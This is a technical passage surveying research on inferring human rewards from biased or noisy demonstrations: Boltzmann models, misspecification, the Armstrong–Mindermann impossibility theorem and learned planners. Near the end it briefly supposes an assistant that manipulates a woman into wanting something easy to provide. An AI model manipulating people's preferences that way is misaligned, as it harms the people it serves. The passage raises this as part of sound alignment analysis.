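The first two premises are nearly true by definition. A task with one state and two actions shows that the third is true of the Boltzmann model. One action is worth θ, which may be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the other is worth 0.

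| θ | Perfect chooser takes the worse action | Boltzmann chooser (β = 1) takes the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 26.9% |
| 2 | never | 11.9% |
| 3 | never | 4.7% |
| 4 | never | 1.8% |

The perfect chooser behaves the same way in every row, but the Boltzmann chooser's error rate differs from row to row, so anyone who knows that rate and the model can work out θ.

Chan and colleagues state the result in terms of *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

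I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

Here π is the demonstrator's policy and H is entropy, which is log n for n equally likely possibilities. With four equally likely values of θ, it is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick one out. Knowing the perfect chooser's policy removes none of this uncertainty, while knowing the Boltzmann chooser's policy removes all of it. The paper's Proposition 2 generalises this to any number n of values of θ. There is always a task with one state and two actions where the Boltzmann policy carries log n of information about the reward and the perfect policy carries none.

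Proposition 1 makes the same claim for deterministic demonstrators, in tasks with any number of states. In the proof, one action earns a reward of θ in every state and the others earn nothing, so a perfect planner always takes that action. The irrational planner follows a different policy for each value of θ, so her actions reveal it. Chan and colleagues call this kind of irrationality artificial and contrived. The proposition shows that imperfect behaviour can carry more information than perfect behaviour, but not that any human bias does.

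Both propositions concern the demonstrator's policy, which a learner knows exactly only after unlimited data. A single choice by the Boltzmann chooser in the table carries about 0.07 of the 2 bits. Even after 100 choices, a learner deciding only between θ = 3 and θ = 4 will be wrong about 20% of the time, because the expected number of errors is about five at θ = 3 and two at θ = 4. Learning from a more reliable demonstrator is even harder, because at β = 5 and θ = 3 she errs only about once in 3.3 million choices.

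The error rate also has to vary with the reward. Someone who takes the worse action 10% of the time, no matter how much reward she loses, has the same error rate in every row of the table, so she reveals no more about θ than a perfect chooser does.

The fourth premise is the most demanding. If the learner doesn't know β, an error rate of 11.9% fits θ = 2 with β = 1, θ = 1 with β = 2, and θ = 4 with β = 0.5 equally well. The example then fails because the learner can't determine θ from the error rate. Chan and colleagues accept that benefiting from irrationality requires a precise model of it.

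A perfect chooser also looks uninformative here partly because the task lets her reveal so little. If the learner can set the tasks, it can offer her a choice between the unknown θ and a sure 2.5, then between θ and a sure 1.5 or 3.5, depending on her first answer. Two perfect choices reveal all 2 bits. The argument that errors help is strongest when the learner can't set the tasks and has to learn from whatever behaviour it sees.

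The value of the extra information depends on what the assistant has to do later. In the original task, it can copy the perfect chooser. But if it later has to choose between θ and a sure 2.5 on her behalf, it needs to know whether θ is above or below 2.5. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks a perfect demonstrator reveals nothing about the reward, a Boltzmann demonstrator reveals everything about it, and the learner needs all of that information to act well under a set of new transition probabilities.

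### Errors in simulated tasks

The propositions show only that suitable tasks exist, so Chan and colleagues also ran simulations to test whether errors also help in tasks not designed for that purpose. They used the 20 random environments and the demonstrators with altered Bellman updates, and gave the learner the correct human model, including the severity of the defect. They measured *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to the true reward, so lower is better.

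Every type of error except loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality, given enough data. The advantage was largest with the longest demonstrations, of 30 steps. The best performer was optimism at ω = 3.16, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1 and the Boltzmann model at β = 10. At n = 0.1 the "illusion of control" is actually the opposite, since the demonstrator thinks all the possible outcomes are almost equally likely. Loss aversion may be the exception because it only replaces the rewards with new ones, and the demonstrator then plans perfectly for those, so nothing in her planning makes her more sensitive to them.

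This result is weaker than the claim that biased people are easier to learn from. Many settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The statistical test compared the perfect planner, which has no settings to choose from, with the best setting of each error type, and a real person's biases won't happen to have the most informative strength.

A small grid shows where the information comes from. It contains holes, which carry a penalty of 10, and two rewards worth between 0 and 4 each. When the larger reward is 4, a perfect planner detours around a hole to reach it, whether the smaller one is worth 0 or 1. A planner who looks only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth more than 0, so an observer can tell from her route whether it is worth anything.

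Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a driving simulator. A car has to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the learner has to infer which of four possible weights the driver puts on keeping up her speed. At each moment the driver plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. The learner is given the number of steps she plans ahead.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of learned to true weights | Score of the resulting driving |
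|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely rewards, a learner that ignores the data has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the driver with the longest horizon reveals almost nothing about her reward. She merges between the two cars whatever her preferences. The drivers with shorter horizons merge there only if they care little about speed, and otherwise overtake by going off the road.

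The log losses are consistent with the learner finding out only whether the short-sighted driver's weight is one that leads to overtaking. That is useful, but far from recovering her reward. If two of the four weights led to overtaking, the learner would be left with two equally likely candidates and a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If only one did, the average log loss would be ¾ × ln 3, or 0.824. These values almost exactly match the results for horizons of 3 and 5.

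The last two columns come from a different method, which searches for the single best-fitting reward. A similarity of 1 means the learned weights point in the same direction as the true ones, and a score of 1 means optimal driving. Chan and colleagues started the search from the true weights to keep it from getting stuck at a poor solution, so the figures overstate what a learner could do on its own. Learning from the driver with a horizon of 5 produced the best driving but not the closest weights.

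Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate irrationally, for instance by planning only a few steps ahead, so that robots learn more from them. This would partly meet the fourth premise, since the learner would know the human model in advance. However, it would work only if people could plan a set number of steps ahead, which the simulations don't test. Another problem is that some of the most informative demonstrations would involve driving off the road.

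## What a wrong human model recovers

In the simulations where errors helped, the learner knew exactly how the demonstrator erred. In practice, a learner fits its human model, f, to behaviour that comes from a different process, g. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward R̂ for which the model predicts the behaviour it observed:

f(R̂) = g(R)

Here R is the true reward, and *misspecification* is any difference between f and g. Without misspecification, R̂ belongs to the same equivalence class as R, but with it R̂ can lie outside that class, as it did when the learner concluded that a short-sighted person preferred the near prize. No human model will ever be exactly right, so it is important to know whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in the reward.

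### Worse than the prior

Chan and colleagues gave demonstrations from their biased demonstrators to a learner that always assumed the Boltzmann model with β = 10. In the random environments and the driving simulator, this mismatch hurt reward inference far more than any of the biases had under the correct model. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior.

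A learner with the correct model can't do worse than its prior on average, because its expected log loss is the entropy of the prior minus the information in the data. In the random environments, the prior alone gives a log loss of ln 64, or 4.16. A learner with the wrong model can exceed its prior's log loss by becoming confident in the wrong reward. In the example of the walker who thinks the gate is locked, three walks by the road cut the learner's probability for the true reward from 80% to about 0.5% and raise its log loss from 0.22 to 5.2.

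Chan and colleagues give an example from the small grid with holes and two rewards. A demonstrator who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't see the reward at the top, so she heads for the one at the bottom. The learner assumes she is a Boltzmann chooser, who would take that path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so it infers that this is true. It treats her path as a comparison of the two rewards, although the path carries no information about the top one.

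Some of the damage may come from the learner's high β, since Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. But a Boltzmann learner with a lower β still could not represent short-sightedness.

### The right bias with the wrong strength

An approximate model of the bias often avoids most of this harm. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength inferred the reward much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model. In the example of the near and far prizes, the person discounts by 0.5 per step, but a learner that assumes any factor below about 0.68 still correctly concludes that the far prize is the better goal.

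The assumed type of bias doesn't have to be exactly right either. Chan and colleagues paired a demonstrator who ignores everything beyond a fixed horizon with a learner that assumed steep discounting. They also tested the reverse, pairing a demonstrator who discounts steeply with a learner that assumed a fixed horizon. Both learners did better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model. This is encouraging, but each simulated demonstrator, unlike a real person, had only one bias, and someone had to tell the learner roughly which one it was.

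### Options the person never had

A learner can be wrong about which options the demonstrator was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices, although a cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

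More data makes the robot more confident in the wrong reward. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to two rewards, one where the cheap pack is better by 1 and one where the flashy pack is better by 1. At β = 1, each purchase of the flashy pack multiplies the odds of the second reward by e, or about 2.7. After five purchases, the robot assigns more than 99% probability to the second reward, even though the first is correct. The shopper may have chosen the best pack she saw every time, so a better model of her noise wouldn't help.

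Freedman and colleagues measured the effect in four grids containing lava and a goal. They drew random sets of paths, one that the simulated human could choose from and one that the robot assumed she could choose from, and had the human demonstrate the best path in her set. They then compared the robot's behaviour with that of a robot that knew her set. The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot often settled on an equally good path. The average loss was much higher for one type, in which the best path was unavailable to the human and each set contained paths missing from the other.

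That combination is dangerous because the options the shopper rejected may be missing from the robot's set. If the set includes all of them, her choice is at least better than those options. But suppose she chose the flashy pack over a stale one that isn't in the robot's set. The robot then infers that the flashy pack is the best option in its set, even though it is the worst.

A small, natural misunderstanding can be enough to mislead the robot. In a fifth grid, the best path avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, but the simulated human takes "goal" to mean the end of the task, so she considers only paths that finish there and demonstrates a long path through lava. The robot assumes she considered the safe path and rejected it, and its resulting behaviour loses 0.666 in a task where reaching the goal is worth 2.

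Freedman and colleagues also prove that some of these errors are harmless on average. This holds when the human would demonstrate the same path from either set, and any pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped. The robot then gains in one case whatever it loses in the other. In practice, the errors are probably not so balanced, since it is easier to overlook a real limit on what someone can do than to imagine a false one.

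This kind of error is at least easy to detect when the person does something outside the robot's set. The robot can then infer that its assumption is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it fall back on a safe default behaviour.

### A tiny model error and a large reward error

These examples involve models that are clearly wrong. Hong and colleagues examine what happens when the model is nearly right. They measure the error in the model by the *policy divergence*, the average of

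ln(π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s))

over the demonstrator's actions, where π* gives her real probabilities and π̃ gives the model's. It is zero only if the two agree. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between θ*, the true numbers that define the reward, and θ̃, the ones the learner infers. They do not measure how well the learned reward would perform elsewhere, because some new environment can always magnify a small disagreement between two rewards.

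Their first result is discouraging. If actions can vary continuously, then for any data and any human model there is a demonstrator whose divergence from the model is as small as we like in every state and under every reward, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. (Hong and colleagues state that the squared error exceeds half the largest possible value, but this can't hold if the inferred reward lies in the middle of the range. The argument does support a quarter.)

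In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers if the parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The learner sees her make one pick, at the very top of the range, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but a quirk makes her a billion times more likely to pick from a narrow strip at the top than the Boltzmann model predicts.

If the strip is a trillionth wide, she picks from it only about once in 1,700 times, and the policy divergence is about 0.01. The strip still has the highest probability density, so the learner technically observed her most likely action. The example works only because the quirk lies exactly where the data fell. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

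### When a better model gives a better reward

Their second result rules out such demonstrators by making an assumption about the shape of the likelihood. If the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c as the reward changes, a property called *strong log-concavity*, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × policy divergence

Here the divergence counts only the states the demonstrator visits under her true reward, so a human model can be badly wrong about states she never visits without increasing the divergence.

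With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood peaks at the inferred reward. Because of the curvature, it is lower at the true reward by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards. This drop can't exceed the policy divergence, because no model can fit the human's behaviour better than the process that produced it. Rearranging gives the bound, which is that the squared distance is at most 2/c times the policy divergence. This version of the argument uses only the curvature of the learner's own model, which the learner could in principle check.

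Strong log-concavity means roughly that, as one part of the reward increases, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Many choices work this way, but Hong and colleagues give a simple exception. From the centre of a three-by-three grid, going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is greater. As θ increases, going up is the best move until θ passes 4, and becomes the best move again when θ reaches 6.

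Someone who often goes up could therefore have a θ near 0 or near 10. The likelihood has two peaks of almost equal height, so a slight error in the model can make the wrong peak higher and move the estimate from one end of the range to the other.

Even when the condition holds, the bound can be loose. One example is a single choice between two options under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, where θ is the difference in value. If θ lies between −4 and 4, the smallest curvature c is about 0.018, so 2/c is about 113. The bound then allows an expected squared error of up to 1.13 for a policy divergence of 0.01. If θ lies between −10 and 10, 2/c is about 44,000. The same difficulty arises when learning from near-perfect choosers.

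Hong and colleagues also bound the policy divergence itself when the demonstrator plans with the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. For a wrong discount factor, the bound is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

With five actions, rewards of up to 4 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on the divergence is about 670, which is too large to rule anything out. The result is useful because it shows that the divergence shrinks to zero as the discount factors converge, provided the rewards are bounded.

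### Tests with simulated and human pilots

Hong and colleagues tested whether reward errors stay small under more natural biases. In three grid layouts, a demonstrator could head past lava for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. The learner knew everything except the goal's value, and it assumed that the demonstrator's planning was noisy but otherwise correct. In fact, she either underestimated the 30% chance of slipping, which drew her towards the goal, or discounted future rewards too steeply, which drew her towards the waypoint. In every layout, small policy divergences went with small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

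The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would push the spacecraft sideways, and others had not finished learning the game.

For the last test, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing and trained one network to imitate them all. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumes skilled piloting could easily mistake the crash site for the target. As the researchers gave the imitation network more weight in the learner's model of the player, the error in the inferred target position fell steadily.

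The trend is reassuring, but the test was favourable. Mixing in the human policy moves the model directly towards the process that produced the data, whereas a real attempt to improve a human model may correct one error and introduce another. The learner also had to infer only one number in each task, so the tests show little about rewards with hundreds or millions of unknowns.

### What each standard model tolerates

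Skalse and Abate, in their 2023 paper, place no such limit on the reward. They ask which demonstrators a learner can misunderstand and still be certain, with unlimited data, of finding the right optimal policies or the right ranking of all policies. Their answers assume that the learner knows the true discount factor and transition probabilities:

| Assumed human model | Right optimal policies guaranteed for | Right ranking guaranteed for |
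|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | perfect choosers who sometimes take each of the best actions | nobody, in general |
| Boltzmann | anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Boltzmann choosers with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | a class with no simple description | maximum causal entropy choosers with any amount of noise |

The assumption of perfect choice tolerates no misspecification, because a learner that makes it must treat every action it sees as one of the best. If the walker takes the road once in a hundred walks, the learner must infer that the road is exactly as good as the lane. A Boltzmann learner would correctly infer from the same walks that the lane is better.

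Skalse and Abate place maximum causal entropy somewhere between the two. It is less tolerant than the Boltzmann model because it gives extra value to having options. Suppose one turning leads straight to a prize worth 1, and another leads to a square with four exits worth 1.5 each. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 who values each turning by its best outcome takes the second 62% of the time. A maximum causal entropy learner with the same β adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the value of the second turning because it has four exits. To match the 62%, the learner infers that each exit is worth only 0.11. It therefore recommends the first turning, although the second is better and the chooser took it most of the time.

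The last column of the table is the most restrictive. If the learner needs the second-best policy as well as the best, a learner that assumes Boltzmann choices is safe only when the person does choose that way. The person's β can vary with the reward, as when someone takes more care over tasks that matter more, but it must be constant within each task.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong, the recovered reward is not guaranteed to have even the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate proved in their 2024 paper on sensitivity that nearly correct values need not give a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023.

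They measure "nearly" with a distance called STARC. It first replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, which removes the parts that can't affect the ranking of policies. It then divides each resulting reward by its size and takes half the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 for almost any two random rewards. A small distance also guarantees that optimising one reward in place of the other loses little, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

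If the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one. In the worst case, the learned reward is no closer to the true reward than a randomly chosen one. The same holds for an error in the transition probabilities.

A single investment shows why. It costs 895 now and pays 1,000 one step later, while doing nothing is worth 0. The investment is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 895 = 5 with a discount factor of 0.9, but −5 with a factor of 0.89. Suppose the right factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes it, but the investor plans with 0.89. At β = 1, she invests only 0.7% of the time, so the learner infers that investing is worth −5 and advises against it. The ranking is exactly reversed, and the STARC distance is 1.

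The discount factors differ by only 0.01, but the amounts are large and nearly cancel, so the small error decides the outcome. Skalse and Abate show that rewards with this property exist in any environment where actions affect what happens next. With a smaller error in the discount factor, larger amounts have the same effect. They note that published estimates of people's discount rates cover a fairly wide range, so a learner's assumed rate is unlikely to be within 0.01 of a person's actual rate.

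For transitions, they describe a person on a grid who believes that the floor is slippery. If she tries to go right, she expects to move right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose she loses 1 for moving straight right and gains 2 for moving along either diagonal. Going right is then worth (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1 to her, so she keeps trying. The floor is dry, and the learner models it as dry, so it infers that she likes moving straight right, when she actually dislikes it and is hoping to slip.

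### Nearly even choices

Skalse and Abate also consider small errors of any kind in the predicted behaviour. They prove that if a human model changes smoothly with the reward, as the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models do, then limiting the size of these errors, however strictly, does not guarantee a STARC distance below 1.

In the simplest case, a person is almost indifferent between two options. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 picks the first option 50.25% of the time if its reward is 0.01 higher than the second's, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 lower. If the assumed model's choice probabilities are off by half a percentage point, we can infer one of these reward functions when the other is true, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

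Excluding small rewards doesn't help. Shaping can make a reward as large as we like without changing any choice, so a reward with large values may still make the options in every decision almost equally good. The learner would have to exclude rewards that have little effect on choices, and it can't always rule out in advance that the true reward is one of them.

### Where the results conflict

Skalse and Abate, in their 2024 paper on sensitivity and a longer treatment of the subject, object to three parts of Hong and colleagues' analysis: how it measures distance, its assumption that a single reward fits the data best, and its reliance on strong log-concavity. These objections largely explain why Hong and colleagues concluded that reward learning improves with better human models, while Skalse and Abate found it highly sensitive to small errors.

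The measured size of an error in the learned reward depends on how distance is defined. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but Hong and colleagues would count it as a large error. Mistaking +0.01 for −0.01 is a tiny error by their measure and the largest possible one by STARC. If an assistant will only use the learned reward to choose among policies, STARC better indicates whether it will choose as the person would. But STARC ignores how much is at stake, so it counts a reversed preference as a serious error even when the person is nearly indifferent and the mistake does her almost no harm.

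Whether the assumption of a single best-fitting reward holds depends on which rewards the learner considers. Skalse and Abate are right that it fails in most realistic problems, because shaping alone gives many rewards that fit equally well. It can hold when only one number is unknown, as in the grid and lander tests. If the learner allows for shaping, the likelihood is flat in some directions, so the curvature c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound no longer limits the error. Hong and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results because the two cover different sets of possible rewards.

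Whether strong log-concavity usually holds is an empirical question. Skalse and Abate call the condition opaque and object that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues had partly addressed this objection by reporting that natural biases in their experiments behaved as the theorem predicts. But those experiments measured how the reward error varied with the policy divergence, not the curvature, and a task without the required curvature can still produce small errors. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound where the condition fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

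The two groups also differ on how often small modelling errors do serious harm, and neither has settled the question. Skalse and Abate analyse the worst case, where one bad pair of rewards can remove a guarantee even if the learner would do well with almost all others. They suggest that prior knowledge about the reward could exclude many of the bad pairs. For example, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are optimal if only a single transition carries reward. Chan and colleagues' simulation results fall between the two positions, since assuming the wrong type of bias did severe damage but assuming a rough version of the right type often worked.

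In the investment example, the loss from the learner's mistake depends on the scale of the amounts. If we divide them all by 1,000, the investor is almost indifferent, and the mistake causes a loss of only 0.005. At the original scale, the loss is 5, but her behaviour is also very different from what the learner's model predicts under the true reward, with a policy divergence of about 4.9. A small error in the discount factor therefore causes a large loss when people weigh large benefits against large drawbacks that nearly cancel them, as they may when deciding whether to retrain for a new career or move to another country.

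## Inferring the human model along with the reward

A wrong human model can badly distort the recovered reward, so it would help to infer the model from the data too. Behaviour then has two unknown causes, the reward and the *planner*, which is the rule by which a person turns a reward into a policy, including her biases and slips. A human model is the learner's assumption about the planner.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone can't separate the reward from the human model, and argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

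### One policy, many explanations

Their argument has these steps:

1. The learner observes only behaviour. At best, it finds out the person's whole policy, meaning what she does in every situation.
2. A planner and a reward explain the policy if the planner, given that reward, produces it.
3. For every possible reward, some planner explains the policy.
4. If a planner and a reward explain the policy, so do the opposite planner and the reward with all its signs reversed.
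5. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd, and the sign-reversed pair is about as simple as the original.
6. So neither the policy nor a preference for simplicity singles out the true reward.

The proof that any reward will do takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward and produce the observed policy regardless. The sign reversal works because two changes of sign cancel out. The opposite planner does with a reward what the original planner would do with its negative. For the walker who doesn't mind mud and always takes the lane, all of these pairs fit:

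| Planner | Reward | Conclusion about the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the total as high as possible | −1 for each step before the last, 10 for getting home | She wants to get home quickly |
| Makes the total as low as possible | 1 for each step before the last, −10 for getting home | She wants to stay out and fails as badly as she can |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing matters to her |
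| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for every action she takes, 0 for the rest | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for every action she takes, 0 for the rest | She does exactly what she least wants |

Watching her in other environments won't distinguish between the first two rows, because they predict the same behavior everywhere. But an assistant that adopted the second reward would keep her walking up and down the lane forever, because under that reward endless steps are worth 10 after discounting and getting home by the lane is worth −8.

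The Boltzmann model has the same symmetry. Its probabilities depend on the product of β and the Q-value, so a negative β with a reversed reward gives the same choices as a positive β with the true one. Researchers rule out the reversed version by assuming that β is positive, an assumption so natural that it is easy to overlook.

An assistant can't avoid this problem by acting cautiously either. For any policy, the shortfall under a reward and the shortfall under the reversed reward add up to the full gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one shortfall is half the gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from Everitt and colleagues (2017), who proved it for a learner that observes a corrupted reward.

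### Why simplicity doesn't break the tie

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In the usual version of this approach, each extra bit of length halves the pair's prior probability.

A short instruction can produce a policy from any pair that explains it by running the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The absurd pairs in the last three rows of the table consist of that program plus a few instructions, so they are almost as short as a pair can be. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few instructions.

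How large "a few" is depends on the programming language, and it could be large in a contrived one. Even a 20-bit difference would favour one pair over another by a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which these basic operations are short, and acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. Choosing a different language does little to help recover the true reward, though, because "find the maximum" and "find the minimum" are equally short in ordinary languages, so any small difference in length could just as easily favour the reversed reward.

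They also conjecture that the pair we would endorse is much more complex than the absurd ones. A program that describes a person's planner has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational. In studies they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which gamble it was rational to choose.

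This part of the argument is qualitative, and there is a reason to doubt it. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may run something like her true planner on her true reward, which would make the true pair about as short as the absurd ones. The conclusion would still hold, because a preference for simpler pairs can't identify the true one if the absurd ones are just as simple.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, since it runs as fast as the policy does. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the last three rows but still allows the reversed pair, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that other absurd pairs can divide the complexity in any proportion.

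### What could break it

The learner might have access to more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards can beat her hand, but Bob has been playing confidently. She calls. She may want money and be judging by the cards, which make a win very likely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging by his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call.

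Suppose we could read Alice's thoughts as a program, and saw that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above half. We could conclude that she wants money only if we assume that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and the parts of a brain have no labels. Watching her on an evening when she knows Bob's hand tells us what she wants only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows. If we ask her what she wants, her answer is also behaviour, so we have to assume that she isn't perfectly contrary.

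The other option is to rule out some planners in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. It concerns what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely, and no observation can establish it. They infer that people share such assumptions because we routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem doesn't show that the assumptions must be strong. Assuming that a person isn't trying to fail is enough to rule out the reversed reward.

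The assumptions also affect what an assistant might do to people. Suppose a woman buys a product because of an advert. Her purchase fits two explanations: she is still rational and now wants the product, or the advert overrode her judgement without changing what she wants. If the assistant gives even a small probability to the first, it may expect to gain by manipulating her into wanting something easy to provide.

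### Choosing from a list of biases

The most direct way to restrict the planners is to list the biases a person might have. Evans and colleagues did this with their learner, which compared temptation, false beliefs and noise as explanations of a detour. Every planner on such a list tries to obtain more of the reward, which rules out the reversed reward.

In the example of the near and far prizes, the learner can tell the far-sighted model from the short-sighted one by moving the far prize one step closer. Suppose it starts out considering the two models equally likely, makes that move, and sees the person go to the near prize on 8 of her next 20 trips. The short-sighted model predicted about 8 and the far-sighted one about 13, so the odds are now about 20 to 1 that she is short-sighted. The learner has identified her bias and her reward together, but only because it chose an informative test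 and its candidate models included her actual bias.

No list of biases is likely to be complete, and some biases are hard to write down in a form that applies to a new task. Shah and colleagues give the example of people's tendency to judge events as more likely if they are easier to recall, which depends heavily on context. In their simulations, they had to replace it with general overconfidence or underconfidence.

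### Learning the planner itself

Shah and colleagues tried to do without a list by training a neural network to represent the planner. They used a *value iteration network*, whose layers approximate the value computation. Given a map and a reward, it outputs a policy. Because the network is differentiable, a learner can hold the reward fixed and adjust the planner until its policy matches the demonstrator's, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the reward.

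To get around the impossibility theorem, they assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way on all similar tasks. That still leaves the reversed reward, so each of their two methods adds an assumption:

- The learner knows the demonstrator's reward on some of the tasks. It trains the planner on those, then uses the trained planner to infer the reward on the others.
- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The learner first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts planner and rewards together to fit the real demonstrator.

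They tested both on random grids of 14 by 14 squares, with 8,000 policies from each simulated demonstrator. In the first method, 7,000 of these came with known rewards. There were six kinds of demonstrator: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, and the naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each came in a version with Boltzmann noise and a version without. The table gives the true reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

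| Learner | All twelve demonstrators | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87 | 47 |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann | 79.7 | 75 | 85 |
| Neural planner, trained on known rewards | 89.5 | 87 | 92 |
| Neural planner, near-optimal start | 86.4 | 87 | 86 |
| Neural planner, random start | 2.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 71.9 | 96 | 48 |

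On average, both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions. Without noise, however, learning the planner was no better than assuming optimality, even for the biased demonstrators. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a noiseless demonstrator usually ends up at the best square, and knowing that square is enough to score well. Much of the overall gain therefore comes from not having to know in advance whether the demonstrator is noisy. The clearest evidence of learning a bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters, on which the learner with known rewards scored about 99%, while the Boltzmann assumption and the learner with the near-optimal start each scored about 76%.

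The planner that started from random values illustrates the theorem. With an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of her actions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, while the planner with the near-optimal start predicted only 63.6%. Yet the reward inferred from the random start was almost worthless. It scored the same 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, as we might expect if the network had learned to ignore the reward. A researcher who could check only the predictions would therefore have chosen the planner that inferred the worse reward.

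The neural planner introduces its own error because it only approximates the value computation. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the method with known rewards and 88.5% for the one with a near-optimal start. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That is true of the noiseless demonstrators, for whom the exact planner did well even though its assumption that they were optimal was wrong. For a noisy but otherwise optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 8.7%, while both learned planners scored over 91%.

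For either method to work as tested, a real person would have to supply thousands of policies, all with the same bias. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a shared planner very strong, because people probably have different biases on different tasks.

### Estimating the rationality coefficient

A much less ambitious approach keeps the Boltzmann model and estimates only β. Ghosal and colleagues do this with a calibration phase, in which the person pursues a reward that the learner already knows. Suppose she chooses between prizes that differ by 1 and picks the worse one 20% of the time. The log odds of picking the better one are ln 4, so β is about 1.4. The learner then uses this value when the reward is unknown. It repeats the calibration for each type of feedback.

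In simulations on coloured grids, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. When the simulated person followed the Boltzmann model, the average error in β was about 0.05, and the learner did almost as well as one that knew β from the start.

They also simulated biased people, to test whether a lower β could substitute for modelling the bias. A lower β helped with short-sightedness and duration neglect. For a person with both biases, the shortfall in reward was 37% of the gap between optimal and random behaviour when the learner assumed β = 1, 11% with a fitted β, and 5% with an exact model of the biases.

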